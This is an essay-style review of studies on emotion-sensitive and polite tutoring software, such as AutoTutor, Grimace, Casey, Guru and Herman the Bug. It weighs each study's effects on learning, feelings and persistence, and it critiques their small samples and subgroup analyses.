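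An algebra tutor provides a clearer example of students' opinions not matching their learning. *Development of an Affect-Sensitive Agent for Aplusix* (Andallaza and Rodrigo, 2013) describes adding an animated character called Grimace to Aplusix, the program in which Baker's group had observed bored students gaming the system. Grimace inferred students' feelings from only two numbers, the steps they took and the time they spent. It treated low values as engagement, middling values as confusion and high values as boredom. It then gave a motivational message that was unrelated to the problem on the screen.

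An early version of Grimace interrupted too often, responding to 82 percent of the log entries in which it classed a student as engaged. Previous trials had shown that such interruptions irritated students who were working well. A revised version cut the figure to 25 percent. Andallaza and Rodrigo then randomly assigned 90 first-year high-school students in Metro Manila to use plain Aplusix or one of the two versions of Grimace for 45 minutes.

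All three groups improved, from about 2 correct answers out of 10 to between 6 and 7. Grimace added no measurable benefit (p = 0.78). In their review, D'Mello and colleagues count 80 students and misreport the students' preference. In the original study, the researchers asked only the two Grimace groups for their opinions, and those students preferred the revised character to the more intrusive one.

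The evidence for even that preference is weak. None of the eight survey statements showed a significant difference by itself, and the overall result comes from a test that treats the eight statements, rather than the 60 students, as the sample. On a six-point scale, students strongly agreed that Grimace "genuinely cares about my learning", with averages of 5.3 and 5.5. Yet they also seem to have agreed that Grimace ignored their feelings, since the averages for that statement were about 2.5 after the researchers had reversed the scale. Perhaps these twelve-year-olds agreed with most of the survey's statements. In any case, students gave nearly the highest possible rating for caring to a program that compared two numbers with a list of thresholds, and its users learned no more algebra than the group without it.

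### Blame, sadness and anger

Sympathy does little, but AutoTutor's developers also tried a sharper tone. Their "Shakeup" version treated students as the cause of their own feelings. It told a frustrated student, "I thought you could handle this but I guess I need to rethink that." The developers hoped that college students would find this engaging, and D'Mello has said that many students were delighted when an animated tutor insulted them, though they would not be if a teacher did it. But the Shakeup version did not improve learning, and Graesser told Education Week that the approach had not "panned out".

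A character can also look unhappy without blaming anyone. In *Tough Love* (2009), Sullins, Craig and Graesser had students read about computers in 12 short parts while an animated face looked either happy or sad at the beginning and end of each part. Students who saw the sad face learned more, but only if they had little prior knowledge, like the students who gained from AutoTutor's sympathy.

Forsyth (2012), in *Positive Versus Negative Agents*, suggests that the happy face misled beginners. They are poor judges of their own understanding, and may have taken a smile as a sign that they were doing well and so made less effort. That could explain why sympathy and sadness both seemed to help them. Affective AutoTutor was sympathetic about feelings but still frowned at wrong answers, so students could learn something about their work from its smiles, which they can't do with a character that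 smiles at the end of every page.

This explanation holds only if the original finding does, and Forsyth's own experiment casts doubt on that finding. She had 48 college students discuss scientific method with two animated characters, a teacher and a fellow student, whose mood was positive, negative or neutral. The students tended to take on the characters' mood, but the mood had no significant effect on what they learned.

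Learning was instead related to how emotionally aroused the students were and to linguistic alignment, a measure of how far the students' and characters' language reflected a shared understanding of the topic. Alignment resembles the coordination in Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's definition of rapport, while a cheerful mood is closer to their positivity. This is weak evidence that coordination with a tutor matters more than the tutor's warmth, since students who understand the topic will naturally talk about it in the tutor's terms.

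The 2022 experiment *Can an angry pedagogical agent enhance mental effort and learning performance* taught programming with a character that reacted to learners' earlier performance with either anger or happiness. Women reported more effort and learned more with the angry character, while men reported slightly less effort. This anger was feedback on performance, whereas Scooter the Tutor, an animated dog, showed anger only to students who were gaming the system.

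### Companions that encourage effort

Some designers have a companion give the encouragement instead of a teacher. *Evidence for Gender Specific Approaches to the Development of Emotionally Intelligent Learning Companions* (Burleson and Picard, 2007) describes Casey, a mirroring companion that kept 11- to 13-year-olds company while they worked on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, players move a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With seven disks, the shortest solution takes 127 moves, so most children new to the puzzle get frustrated.

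Casey copied half of the children with a four-second delay, leaning when they leaned and swaying when they squeezed the mouse. For the other half, it replayed movements recorded from earlier children. After four minutes, Casey offered either affective support or a hint about the smaller disks. For affective support, it listened to how the child felt and reminded them that the mind, like a muscle, grows stronger with exercise. Casey then said goodbye, and the children could reply with one of three buttons, including "Ok glad you are finally going". They could continue with the puzzle for up to 15 minutes in total or quit at any time.

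Burleson and Picard had expected children to persist longer, feel less frustrated and bond more closely with Casey when it mirrored and comforted them. Neither mirroring nor comfort had these effects overall. The experiment did not measure learning. It was also a weak test of the growth-mindset message. Every child, including those who later received only hints, first watched a slide show of about ten minutes built around that message, so Casey could only remind children of it.

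The best-known companions are Jane and Jake in Wayang Outpost, a geometry tutor from the University of Massachusetts Amherst that its developers later turned into MathSpring. When the tutor's sensors detected frustration, the character first mirrored the student's expression and voiced the same feeling, with lines such as "Sometimes I get frustrated when solving these math problems," quoted in The Hechinger Report, an education news site. The character then talked about the value of effort. The developers considered this second step essential, presumably because a companion that only shares a student's frustration gives the student no reason to continue.

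Beverly Park Woolf, who led the project, told Education Week that students who spent a week with the tutor passed state tests at a rate 10 percent higher than classmates who spent the same time in ordinary geometry lessons. That comparison doesn't show how much the companions contributed, because the tutor also provided hints and realistic problems. The developers also reported that students took longer to get bored with the emotion-sensitive version than with the plain one, and were more likely afterwards to call mathematics important and to believe they were good at it.

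Girls began less confident than boys and ended more confident. Boys were in a hurry to move on and often switched the characters off. An off switch is a simple way to avoid unwanted sympathy, and it requires no detector. But it makes boys and girls harder to compare, because many of the boys had stopped receiving the messages.

In 2002, Gregory Aist and colleagues avoided the problem of detection by having human helpers add emotional support to the Reading Tutor, a Carnegie Mellon University program that listens to children read aloud. Children who received the support kept going for longer. The extra time may be valuable for a child who would otherwise give up on reading, but it doesn't show that the children read better. Encouragement chosen by an attentive adult may also do more than a message triggered by a sensor.

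Support from a familiar person can also reach students by video. D'Mello and colleagues describe two small trials in ASSISTments, a mathematics homework system, in which teachers recorded messages about the value of a hard exercise and the importance of effort. Students felt slightly more positive in one trial, which had 24 participants, and completed more of their homework in the other, which had 60.

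### Messages that give students something to do

In two cases, messages about motivation did improve learning, and in both the messages did more than comfort the learner. Jeanine DeFalco and colleagues (2018) tested several kinds of motivational message in a game that trains soldiers to treat battlefield casualties. The program displayed a message when it detected frustration. Messages meant to strengthen trainees' self-efficacy, their belief that they could succeed at the task, improved learning. Messages based on group identity or on the value of the training did not. If the researchers had tested only one of those other kinds, they might have concluded that motivational messages do not work.

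In the second case, which involved no emotion detection, Amber Strain and Sidney D'Mello asked 93 people to spend 45 minutes studying the US Constitution and Bill of Rights, which many readers find dull. They told one group to imagine applying for a job as a copy-editor at a powerful law firm and to check the text for errors. A second group checked for errors without imagining the job, and a third just studied. The group that imagined the job scored higher on the test than the other two and reported less confusion and frustration. The second group had also checked for errors, so the advantage seems to come from the new purpose the learners gave the task. A follow-up with 138 people again found benefits for feelings and learning.

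Strain and D'Mello's technique changes how learners interpret the work before they get bored, whereas a sympathetic remark acknowledges their boredom but leaves the work as pointless as before. However, imagining a job might stop helping after a few lessons, and the participants were reading a text without a tutor interrupting them.

### When sympathy makes things worse

Sympathy can also do harm, as it apparently did to the knowledgeable students in AutoTutor's first session. James Lester's group studied this risk in the game Crystal Island by asking players how they felt, which avoided false alarms. In an experiment with 35 college students, characters responded with either parallel or reactive empathy. In parallel empathy, the character shows the same feeling as the student, such as frustration when the student is frustrated. In reactive empathy, it shows a different feeling that suits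 the situation, such as sadness that the student is frustrated.

Jennifer Robison, Scott McQuiggan and Lester (2009) then examined how students felt after a character had responded to them. Students sometimes felt worse after a response that was meant to help. A tutor should therefore weigh the possible harm against the possible benefit before it responds to a feeling, and sometimes it should do nothing. Even a program that detected feelings perfectly would still have to determine whether the student wanted a response.

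### Small samples and searches for subgroups

The table separates what each tactic did to learning, feelings and persistence. A dash means that there is no result to compare.

| Tactic | Learning | Feelings and opinions | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy that blames the material (Affective AutoTutor) | Higher for beginners in session two; lower for knowledgeable students in session one | Tutor seemed more human over time | – |
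| Remarks that blame the student (Shakeup) | No benefit | – | – |
| Sad rather than happy face | Higher for beginners in one study; no effect of mood in another | Students caught the characters' mood | – |
| Angry rather than happy feedback | Higher for women | Women reported more effort, men slightly less | – |
| Motivational messages (Grimace) | No effect | Less intrusive version preferred | – |
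| Mirroring and comfort (Casey) | Not measured | No overall effect | No overall effect |
| Shared frustration, then praise of effort (Wayang Outpost) | Higher than in ordinary lessons, but companions not isolated | More confidence, especially among girls | Slower to get bored; boys often switched companions off |
| Support from human helpers (Reading Tutor) | – | – | Longer |
| Self-efficacy messages for frustrated trainees | Higher | – | – |
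| An imagined purpose for the work | Higher | Less confusion and frustration | – |

Many of the positive entries apply only to some students. D'Mello and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their review, where a strategy's effect almost always depended on a student trait, such as gender, prior knowledge or aptitude, or a feature of the lesson. They concluded that tutors should stop treating all learners alike. But we would also expect this pattern if most of these tactics had little effect and researchers looked at several subgroups in small samples, because some groups would appear to benefit by chance.

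The AutoTutor result illustrates the problem. Dividing 84 students by tutor and by prior knowledge leaves about 21 in each group, and the researchers could make four comparisons, one for each level of knowledge in each session. If sympathy had no effect on anyone, the probability of at least one significant result in four independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold would be

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

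With groups of 21, a difference must also reach about 0.6 standard deviations to count as significant, so any significant result will look large even if the true effect is small. Beginners may well have benefited, but the size of the benefit is almost unknown, since the range around the estimate of 0.713 runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.3.

Casey's results for girls are weaker still. Girls who received both mirroring and comfort reported less frustration than girls who received only one, but one of the groups in that comparison had only five girls. Burleson and Picard list about 14 outcomes. Testing each separately for girls and boys would mean 28 comparisons, with a 76 percent chance of at least one false positive if the outcomes were independent. Burleson and Picard did not predict the gender differences and found them only after their main hypotheses had failed.

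The gender findings do not form a clear picture. Girls seemed to gain from comfort in the studies of Casey and Wayang Outpost, while women gained from anger in the programming experiment. A designer who acted on all of these results would have to build a tutor that comforts girls but scolds young women. It is easy to invent an explanation for each result afterwards.

Small samples can also hide real benefits. With 30 students in each group, the Aplusix experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The margin of error for the revised Grimace runs from a loss of about 0.6 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.4, and a gain of 0.4 would easily justify adding a few messages.

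An experimenter needs about 500 students, split into two equal groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.25. Checking whether the effect differs by that much between girls and boys takes about 2,000. Laboratories that fitted each student with a posture chair and a pressure-sensitive mouse could not reach such numbers, but developers of an online tutor could run an experiment of that size by switching the sympathetic messages on and off at random.

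## Changing the task in response to emotion

Affective AutoTutor consoled a confused student and then gave the hint it would have given anyway. Other tutoring systems respond to confusion by changing the lesson. They explain more, repeat a point or set an easier exercise, often without mentioning feelings.

### Correct answers that sound unsure

An ordinary tutor confirms a correct answer and moves on. UNC-ITSPOKE, the spoken physics tutor, also checks whether the student sounded sure. If not, it adds the explanation it normally saves for wrong answers, on the theory that a student who is right but unsure still has a gap in understanding. Suppose it asks which forces act on a man who has just let go of his keys, and the student uncertainly says "gravity". The tutor confirms the answer and explains that gravity is the only force on the man and is also called his weight, before asking about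 its direction. On harder points, it asks follow-up questions instead of explaining.

In *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation*, Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011) compared this tutor with a version that ignored uncertainty and one that added the same kind of explanation at random points. They randomly assigned 72 students to the three versions. Students who got the explanations when they sounded unsure learned slightly more than both other groups, but the difference was significant only for some students. With about 24 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations.

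The detector also missed many unsure answers, so students got fewer explanations than the researchers had expected. When it correctly recognised uncertainty and the tutor responded, students did better on that part of the lesson. Students who got more of the explanations also learned more overall, but this correlation is weaker support for the method than it seems, because the tutor added an explanation only after a correct answer, so students who knew more physics had more chances to receive one.

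Forbes-Riley and Litman later made the tutor respond to disengagement as well, such as when a student answers a question about velocity with "same same same". If a disengaged answer was correct, the tutor displayed a chart of the student's progress and a short tip. If it was wrong, the student got a tip and an easy fill-in-the-blank question. *Adapting to Multiple Affective States in Spoken Dialogue* (2012) reports a trial in which a hidden person detected the disengagement. Motivation rose among the students who received these responses most often. Scooter the Tutor also sets extra exercises, but for students who game the system.

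Litman and Forbes-Riley then tested a fully automatic version on 67 college students (*Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System*, 2014). The table shows their average normalized gains as percentages, with the number of students in parentheses.

| Version of the tutor | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feelings | 38.7 (11) | 54.6 (11) | 46.6 (22) |
| Responds to disengagement | 62.2 (10) | 40.6 (12) | 51.4 (22) |
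| Responds to disengagement and uncertainty | 58.8 (7) | 47.5 (16) | 53.2 (23) |

The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). Men learned significantly more when the tutor responded to disengagement than when it ignored feelings, while the differences among women were not significant. In an earlier experiment with a hidden operator, one way of responding to uncertainty had helped only women. Litman and Forbes-Riley suggest that different feelings may matter more for men and for women. The eleven men who used the plain tutor may also have done badly by chance, since the eleven women who used it did better than either of the other groups of women. This time no group received the extra exercises at random points, so even a real benefit for men might have come from the exercises rather than their timing.

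### Wandering attention

GazeTutor responds to inattention, which often comes before boredom. In *Gaze tutor*, D'Mello, Olney and colleagues (2012) used an eye tracker to follow students' gaze while an animated character explained biology. When a student seemed distracted, the character said something like "Please pay attention" and repeated what the student had probably missed. All 48 students used this version for some topics and one that didn't respond to their gaze for others, so each student served as their own comparison.

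The reminders drew students' eyes back to the lesson, though less effectively as time went on, and students scored higher on questions that required deep reasoning. D'Mello and colleagues report that the effect on overall learning depended on scholastic aptitude. Students with high aptitude gained substantially and average students gained a little, but students with low aptitude did somewhat worse than with the ordinary version. Hearing an explanation again probably helps a student who could have followed it the first time, but it may do nothing for one who looked away because it made no sense.

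GazeTutor's trigger was crude because it treated five seconds without a detected gaze as inattention, which would include a student who had closed their eyes to concentrate on the character's voice. The study also had no version that repeated material at random moments, so the repetition might have helped regardless of where students were looking.

In *Breaking out of the Lab*, Hutt, Krasich and colleagues added that comparison when they tried the idea in high-school biology classes. Their tutor, Guru, used an eye tracker that cost about $100 and estimated from the last 30 seconds of eye movements whether a student's mind was wandering. Because the estimates were only moderately accurate, the researchers looked for responses that would do little harm when an estimate was wrong. Guru repeated a point or asked a question about it, sometimes using the student's name, and never accused anyone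 of not listening.

In a first trial with 103 students, the estimated probability of mind wandering averaged 0.60 just before Guru intervened and 0.10 just afterwards. Part of that drop would have happened anyway, because Guru was most likely to intervene when the estimate was high, and unusually high estimates tend to fall on their own.

The second trial had 184 students in three groups. Guru responded to the eye tracker for 107 of them, stepped in at simulated moments for 41 and never stepped in for 36. The groups did equally well on a test straight after the lesson. Three weeks later, the students filled in the gaps from memory in a summary of each topic. Students who had started with little knowledge of a topic remembered more of it if Guru had stepped in exactly once during the lesson.

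That last condition undermines the result. Hutt and colleagues excluded the 155 first-group lessons in which Guru never intervened, then split the rest by whether it intervened once or more than once. If a student triggered only one response, their attention had probably wandered only briefly. The comparison groups included students whose attention wandered for long stretches, so the students with one response might have remembered more even without it. Keeping all 107 students together would have given a fairer comparison.

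The delayed benefit may still be real. Hutt and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Caitlin Mills and others in which readers had to explain a passage in their own words when their minds seemed to have wandered. If they explained it poorly, they had to reread parts of it. They understood the text no better at first but remembered more of it a week later. A test at the end of the lesson could therefore miss some of the benefit of changing the task.

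### Feedback for a confused child

iTalk2Learn, which teaches fractions to primary-school children and encourages them to think aloud, combines comfort with changes to the task. Before automating it, Grawemeyer, Mavrikis and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of feedback on students' affective states*, had hidden operators send prewritten messages to 26 children aged nine and ten. Researchers then labelled each child's feelings before and after every message. The table shows how often children who were confused before a message were engaged in the task after it.

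| Kind of message | What it told or asked the child | Confused children who became engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | You're working hard, keep going | 68% |
| Direct instruction | Use the comparison box to compare the fractions | 67% |
| Change of task | Click "next" when you are ready | 63% |
| Reflection | What do you notice about the two fractions? | 48% |
| Thinking aloud | What are you thinking? | 38% |
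| Hint or question about the problem | Fractions need the same denominator before you add them | 34% |
| Mathematical vocabulary | Explain that again using "numerator" and "denominator" | 25% |

Encouragement ended confusion as often as instruction did, and Grawemeyer and colleagues suggest that it may matter as much as help with the problem. But they measured only feelings, so a child who clicked "next" and left a problem unsolved could count as no longer confused. Some observations also ended 20 seconds after the child closed the message, which may be too soon for a hint that makes a child think to work. The operators did not choose messages at random, so they may have sent encouragement to children who were already close to a solution.

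For the automatic version, the designers used these human-operated trials to train two Bayesian networks, models that calculate probabilities from several pieces of evidence. The networks chose the type of feedback and how to present it, based on how the child seemed to feel. *Affective learning: improving engagement and enhancing learning with affect-aware feedback* (Grawemeyer, Mavrikis and colleagues, 2017) compared this automatic version in ordinary classrooms with one that considered only the child's performance. Children who used the emotion-sensitive version were less bored and less often off task. The researchers say only that it "may have an effect" on learning. The study was a quasi-experiment, without full random assignment, so the two groups may have differed from the start. It also cannot show whether the encouragement or the better choice of task support reduced the boredom.

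### Confusing students on purpose

Some researchers add difficulty instead of removing it. They reason that a student who notices a contradiction has to think about the material to resolve it, and that this thinking produces the learning. *Confusion* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014) describes several ways to confuse students, such as telling them that a correct answer is wrong. In another experiment, people who had studied how a doorbell works had to figure out why one gave a short ding and then went silent.

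The best-known experiments used two animated characters who disagreed. In *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014), Sidney D'Mello, Blair Lehman, Reinhard Pekrun and Art Graesser had students discuss flawed research studies with a tutor character and a fellow-student character. In some discussions one or both characters gave a wrong opinion, and the student had to decide who was right. A similar discussion in Lehman's later work was about a diet pill study in which users lost ten pounds in a month and people who took nothing lost no weight. One character objected that the comparison group should have taken a pill too, and the other saw nothing wrong.

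The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 63 and 76 students, and contradictions made students more confused both times. Students who were confused by the contradictions did substantially better on later tests, including tests of applying the ideas to new cases. Contradictions that did not confuse students had no effect on their learning.

This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison. The researchers could decide who saw a contradiction, but not who became confused by it. A student has to be paying attention and know something about the subject to notice that two opinions conflict, and such students may learn more anyway. Lehman and Graesser observe that learners often dismiss a contradiction without comparing the two opinions.

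An invented example shows how the comparison could mislead. With or without a contradiction, the attentive half of a class would score 70 percent and the other half 50. Only the attentive students notice the contradiction and become confused. They average 70, compared with 60 for a similar class that saw no contradiction, although the contradiction taught nobody anything. The randomized comparison is between the two whole classes, which both average 60. If the same students join both kinds of discussion, lasting differences between them partly cancel out, but a student may still be more attentive to one topic than another.

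Contradictions also do not account for most of the confusion in such lessons. Lehman (2014), in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, repeated the procedure with 180 students. Because students are reluctant to admit their own confusion, she asked them whether a classmate would be confused at that point. They said yes in 59 percent of the discussions with a contradiction and 53 percent without one.

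Research on another kind of deliberate difficulty gives a further reason for caution. Several studies had reported that people remember material better if they deliberately make errors while studying it, even with the correct answers in front of them. *Erring on the Side of Caution* describes two preregistered attempts by an independent team to reproduce this benefit, both of which failed. These failures do not refute the confusion experiments, because making a known error on purpose is different from working out which of two opinions is right, but the confusion experiments need the same kind of independent test.

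### A new reason to do the same task

Instructed reappraisal changes what the material means to the learner without changing the material itself, as in the imagined law-firm job that Strain and D'Mello tested in *Affect Regulation During Learning* (2015). D'Mello and colleagues report that in the first experiment, people who imagined the job learned more than people who only checked for errors, but reported no more engagement. Higher engagement therefore doesn't explain the difference in learning, at least as far as people could report it. In the follow-up, the researchers compared the imagined job with finding one's own way to reinterpret the task, hiding all outward signs of emotion, and receiving no special instructions. Reappraisal again improved engagement, mood and learning.

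Reappraisal, a related technique, seems to work with children. Davis and Levine (2013), in *Emotion Regulation Strategies That Promote Learning*, showed a sad film to 126 children aged 6 to 13 and told some of them to think differently about how important the events were or how they would turn out. This improved their memory for educational information.

The people who imagined the job were less confused than the others and learned more, but in the experiments with disagreeing characters, the confused students learned more. A tutor that aimed for a particular level of confusion could therefore get one of these cases wrong. In both cases, learners may have had a reason to examine the material closely, whether to settle a disagreement or to do well at an imagined job.

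### Comfort and task support in the same experiment

None of these experiments fully separates the effects of comfort from those of help with the task. That would require a test of learning and four groups of students, whose tutor responded to the same signs of trouble with sympathy, an explanation, both, or neither. Burleson and Picard's experiment with Casey came close to this design by giving some children comfort and others a hint about the puzzle, but no child got both or neither, and the experiment did not measure learning. The AutoTutor experiment varied the sympathy and kept the rules for task support the same, while the UNC-ITSPOKE experiment varied the explanations and offered no sympathy.

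Lehman's dissertation comes closest, in two experiments that used the same research studies and disagreeing characters. In one, 208 students got different kinds of help after the disagreement. Some had to defend their opinion in writing, some read an explanation of the concept, and others did both, either one after the other or with the text in front of them as they wrote. Students who wrote with the text in front of them tended to do best on the later tests, though students who only read did just as well on one of the three. Lehman counted p-values of up to 0.10 as significant, instead of the usual 0.05.

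In the other experiment, all 180 students did the task that had worked best, writing an argument with the text at hand. Before the task, the tutor character gave each student one of four messages. One was simple encouragement, and each of the others added either that the material was hard, that the tutor had explained it badly, or that confusion is a good thing in learning. The different messages made no clear difference to results on any of the three tests.

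Every student in that experiment got some encouragement, so it tested the wording and not whether encouragement helps at all. One group in the first experiment had done the same task without encouragement, but Lehman recruited the two sets of students separately, so comparing them would not be a randomized test. Together, the experiments suggest that the type of task support matters more than the wording of the encouragement.

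Students seem to want task support too. In Lehman's survey, confused students preferred more information, feedback or the correct answer over supportive comments or a change of task. In the expert tutoring sessions she analysed, human tutors most often responded to confusion by explaining the material directly. Neither finding shows what helps students learn, since a student who wants to be told the answer may learn more by working it out.

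Changing the task has not clearly worked better than offering sympathy. UNC-ITSPOKE and Guru produced no overall gain in test scores straight after the lesson, and GazeTutor mainly helped students who were already able. But an unnecessary explanation mostly wastes a student's time, whereas a tutor that sends a sympathetic message to someone who is concentrating also gets their feelings wrong. Explanations can change feelings too. D'Mello and Graesser describe an experiment in which readers found an unfamiliar poem confusing alone but interesting once they had some background information.

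### When comfort gets in the way

If students learn by resolving their confusion, a tutor can do harm by ending it too early. A tutor risks this when it makes the student feel better by giving away the answer, moving to an easier topic or implying that the gap in understanding doesn't matter. Sympathy alone does not end confusion too early as long as the problem stays on the screen, as it did in AutoTutor. In the iTalk2Learn trial, each of the three messages that most often ended confusion could in principle have done so without improving the child's understanding of fractions.

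Leaving students confused doesn't help if they lack the knowledge to resolve the confusion. D'Mello and colleagues call confusion productive when it concerns the material, the student is trying to resolve it and is able to, and help is available if needed. A tutor can check some of this from the student's behaviour. A student who has tried two different ways of comparing 3/8 and 2/5 is still making progress and may need only a remark that these comparisons take time, but one who has made the same mistake three times probably needs an explanation.

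Lehman describes a compromise that Kurt VanLehn and colleagues recommended after studying more than 100 hours of human tutoring. The tutor prompts the student to reason towards an answer, then asks the student to explain it, and gives the solution only if the student cannot reach one. The tutor can offer sympathy throughout the first two steps without doing the student's thinking.

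## Politeness, small talk and a friendly character

A tutor can also be friendly to every student throughout a lesson without estimating what anyone feels. It can word its hints politely, make small talk or appear on the screen as a cartoon insect. Such a tutor avoids the false alarms of an emotion detector, but it treats a student who enjoys the company the same as one who just wants to finish the algebra.

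### One hint, several wordings

When a student learning to use a factory simulation forgets to save the factory, a blunt tutor might respond, "You did not save your factory. Save it now." Politeness theory, which Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed from the sociologist Erving Goffman's work, explains why this might sting. They argued that people in all cultures want approval, which they called positive face, and want to act without interference, which they called negative face. The tutor's first sentence threatens positive face because it is a criticism, and the second threatens negative face because it is an order.

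The tutor could give the same hint more gently:

| Wording | What makes it gentler |
|---|---|
| "The factory parameters need saving." | It does not mention who forgot |
| "Do you want to save the factory now?" | The student can refuse |
| "I would save the factory now." | It is advice, not an order |
| "How about if we save our factory now?" | Saving becomes a joint task |

All four wordings recommend the same action, so an experimenter can vary the politeness without changing the task support. But they are not equally clear. A student who takes "Do you want to save the factory now?" as a real question might answer no and lose the work.

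### The politeness effect in the laboratory

In *The Politeness Effect* (2005), Wang, Johnson and colleagues tested these wordings on students learning to use the factory simulation. A hidden human tutor decided what to tell each student, and a program phrased it. The designers had scored every sentence template on both kinds of face, and the program used the template whose scores were closest to a target. The target varied between moderate and high politeness for a randomly chosen half of the students and stayed at the minimum for the rest.

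The polite group averaged 19.5 points on a final test and the blunt group 15.6, a standardized difference of 0.70. Wang and colleagues named this the politeness effect and reported it again in a 2008 journal article. The analysis included only 37 students, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.4. The students also took no test before the lesson, so the scores don't measure learning gains, and the polite group may have known more at the start.

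Wang and colleagues started with 51 students and kept 37, leaving out cases with technical problems, students with very extreme personality profiles, and students who could do the task without help. The last group had the least use for hints, so their wording probably mattered little to these students. Excluding them would make politeness look more effective than it is for students in general.

Politeness seemed to help the students who relied on the tutor. Among the 28 with no engineering background, the polite group averaged 18.8 and the blunt group 14.1. There was little difference among the nine engineers, but that is too few students to rule out a benefit. The polite group also did clearly better among students who received at least 20 messages, which makes sense because wording can only affect students who read the hints. The gap was widest among the 13 who had said they preferred indirect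 help (20.4 against 13.0).

A second experiment did not confirm the claim about preferences. Wang and Johnson (2008), in *The Politeness Effect in an Intelligent Foreign Language Tutoring System*, had adults spend two hours learning Iraqi Arabic from a program that corrected their pronunciation and answers. A blunt correction read, "No, that means 'This is a sergeant.' Try again." The polite version began with a remark that the question is usually hard and ended with "How about we try it again?" Because that remark also offered some sympathy by blaming the material, the experiment did not test politeness alone.

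Among the 50 people in the analysis, the polite group averaged 7.1 correct answers and the blunt group 6.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63). The polite group did better on questions with spoken answers (5.1 against 3.6) but somewhat worse on multiple choice. People took quizzes only on the lessons they had reached, so these totals also depend on how fast they worked. People who had said they preferred indirect help didn't benefit more from politeness than others did, but the questionnaire that measured this preference was very unreliable.

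The polite group's confidence in learning Arabic rose more than twice as much as the blunt group's, but their sense of autonomy was no higher. This does not fit well with the theory that polite hints work by protecting negative face, since students who received them should then have felt freer to make their own decisions.

### Politeness in chemistry courses

Bruce McLaren and colleagues tested the idea outside the laboratory with a tutor for stoichiometry, the arithmetic of chemical reactions. One version told students, "Convert the units of the first item now", and the other suggested, "Let's convert the units of the first item." *Studying the Learning Effect of Personalization and Worked Examples*, by McLaren, Koedinger and Yaron, describes the first three trials in the table. In the first two, the researchers compared a conversational style with a formal one. That made no difference,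 so they switched to politeness.

| Setting | Students | Wording under test | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real courses, 2006 | 63 | Conversational or formal | No significant difference |
| Real courses, 2006 | 60 | Conversational or formal | No significant difference |
| Real courses, 2007 | 81 | Polite or direct | Polite slightly better, at the edge of significance |
| Laboratory, 2009 | Over 100 | Polite or direct | Polite better for beginners, worse for knowledgeable students |
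| High-school classes, published 2011 | 132 | Polite or direct | No overall difference |

The laboratory result resembles the one for Affective AutoTutor, whose sympathetic responses helped only beginners. *How Much Assistance is Needed for Discovery Learning?* gives preliminary figures from McLaren, in which college students who knew little chemistry did better with the polite tutor, by 0.73 standard deviations on an immediate test and 0.46 on a delayed one. Students who already knew some chemistry did worse with it, by 0.49 and 0.13. If the two groups were the same size, politeness raised the average immediate score by only 0.12 standard deviations. Only about 25 students of each kind used each version, so the apparent harm to knowledgeable students may be due to chance.

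High-school students did not show the same pattern. McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer (2011), in *Polite web-based intelligent tutors*, found no benefit from politeness on an immediate or a delayed test, even among students who began with little knowledge of chemistry. They did find a benefit for students who made the most errors while using the tutor. Students made these errors after the polite or blunt hints had begun, so politeness could have affected the error count, even if errors may be a good sign of who needs help. If politeness prevented some errors, the high-error students in the two groups were not comparable.

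With 132 students, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could also have missed a small benefit. McLaren and colleagues suggest that wording might matter less in a real course because classrooms are full of distractions, and because the tutor's ordinary hints and feedback may teach so well that a change of tone adds little.

The first three trials also tested having students alternate between solving problems and studying worked examples, which show the solution step by step. These students learned as much as the others but spent 21 percent less time on the material. Neither the conversational nor the polite wording had as clear an effect.

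Politeness is still easy to add, so even a small benefit for struggling beginners would justify it. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that politeness is a major part of good tutoring.

### What an on-screen character adds

England restricts names, avatars and the word "I" in AI products for schools, so it matters how much a character contributes. The most influential early claim about this came from a study of Herman the Bug, a talkative and slightly rude insect that gave advice in a biology program called Design-A-Plant. Students chose roots, stems and leaves that would help a plant survive in a particular environment. Herman flew around the screen, dived into the plant and went bungee jumping when students finished a problem.

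Lester, Converse and colleagues (1997), in *The Persona Effect*, made five versions of Herman and tested each on about 20 children, with an average age of 12. One version combined animated explanations with spoken advice. Others gave only general principles, such as that small leaves catch less sunlight, or only specific instructions, such as to choose a long stem. In a muted version, Herman introduced the problems and congratulated the children but gave no advice when they made mistakes.

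The children liked every version. On a five-point scale, those with the muted Herman rated its helpfulness with errors 4.6 on average and the usefulness of its advice 4.5, about the same as children whose Herman did give advice. But the muted version and the one that gave only specific instructions improved test results less than the three that explained principles, so the children's ratings did not show which version had taught them more.

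Lester and colleagues concluded that the mere presence of a lifelike character improves how students see a lesson, which they called the persona effect. But they acknowledged that every child in the experiment had a character, so there was no comparison group. The children might have enjoyed designing plants just as much without one. The overall improvement from the first test to the second is also less certain than the paper suggests, because the statistic it reports (F = 2.88) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, not below 0.05.

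Later experiments cast doubt on the persona effect as an explanation for learning. Wang and colleagues reviewed several of them and called the effect "at best unreliable". In one, by Elisabeth André and others, an animated character made material seem easier but did not improve learning. In another, by Timothy Bickmore, people liked a character that responded to them socially but learned no more from it, which is evidence against small talk as a teaching aid. Two further studies found that the learning benefit came from the character's voice rather than its animated body.

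Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, find a benefit from characters. *How Effective are Pedagogical Agents for Learning?* (2013) combined 43 studies with 3,088 participants and found a small but significant effect on learning. *Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents predicted by diverse theories* (2021) found an advantage of 0.20 over lessons without a character, measured in g, which is d corrected for small samples. Two-dimensional characters tended to do better (0.38) than three-dimensional ones (0.11). Voice, movement and gestures made no clear difference, contrary to what the two studies of voice suggest.

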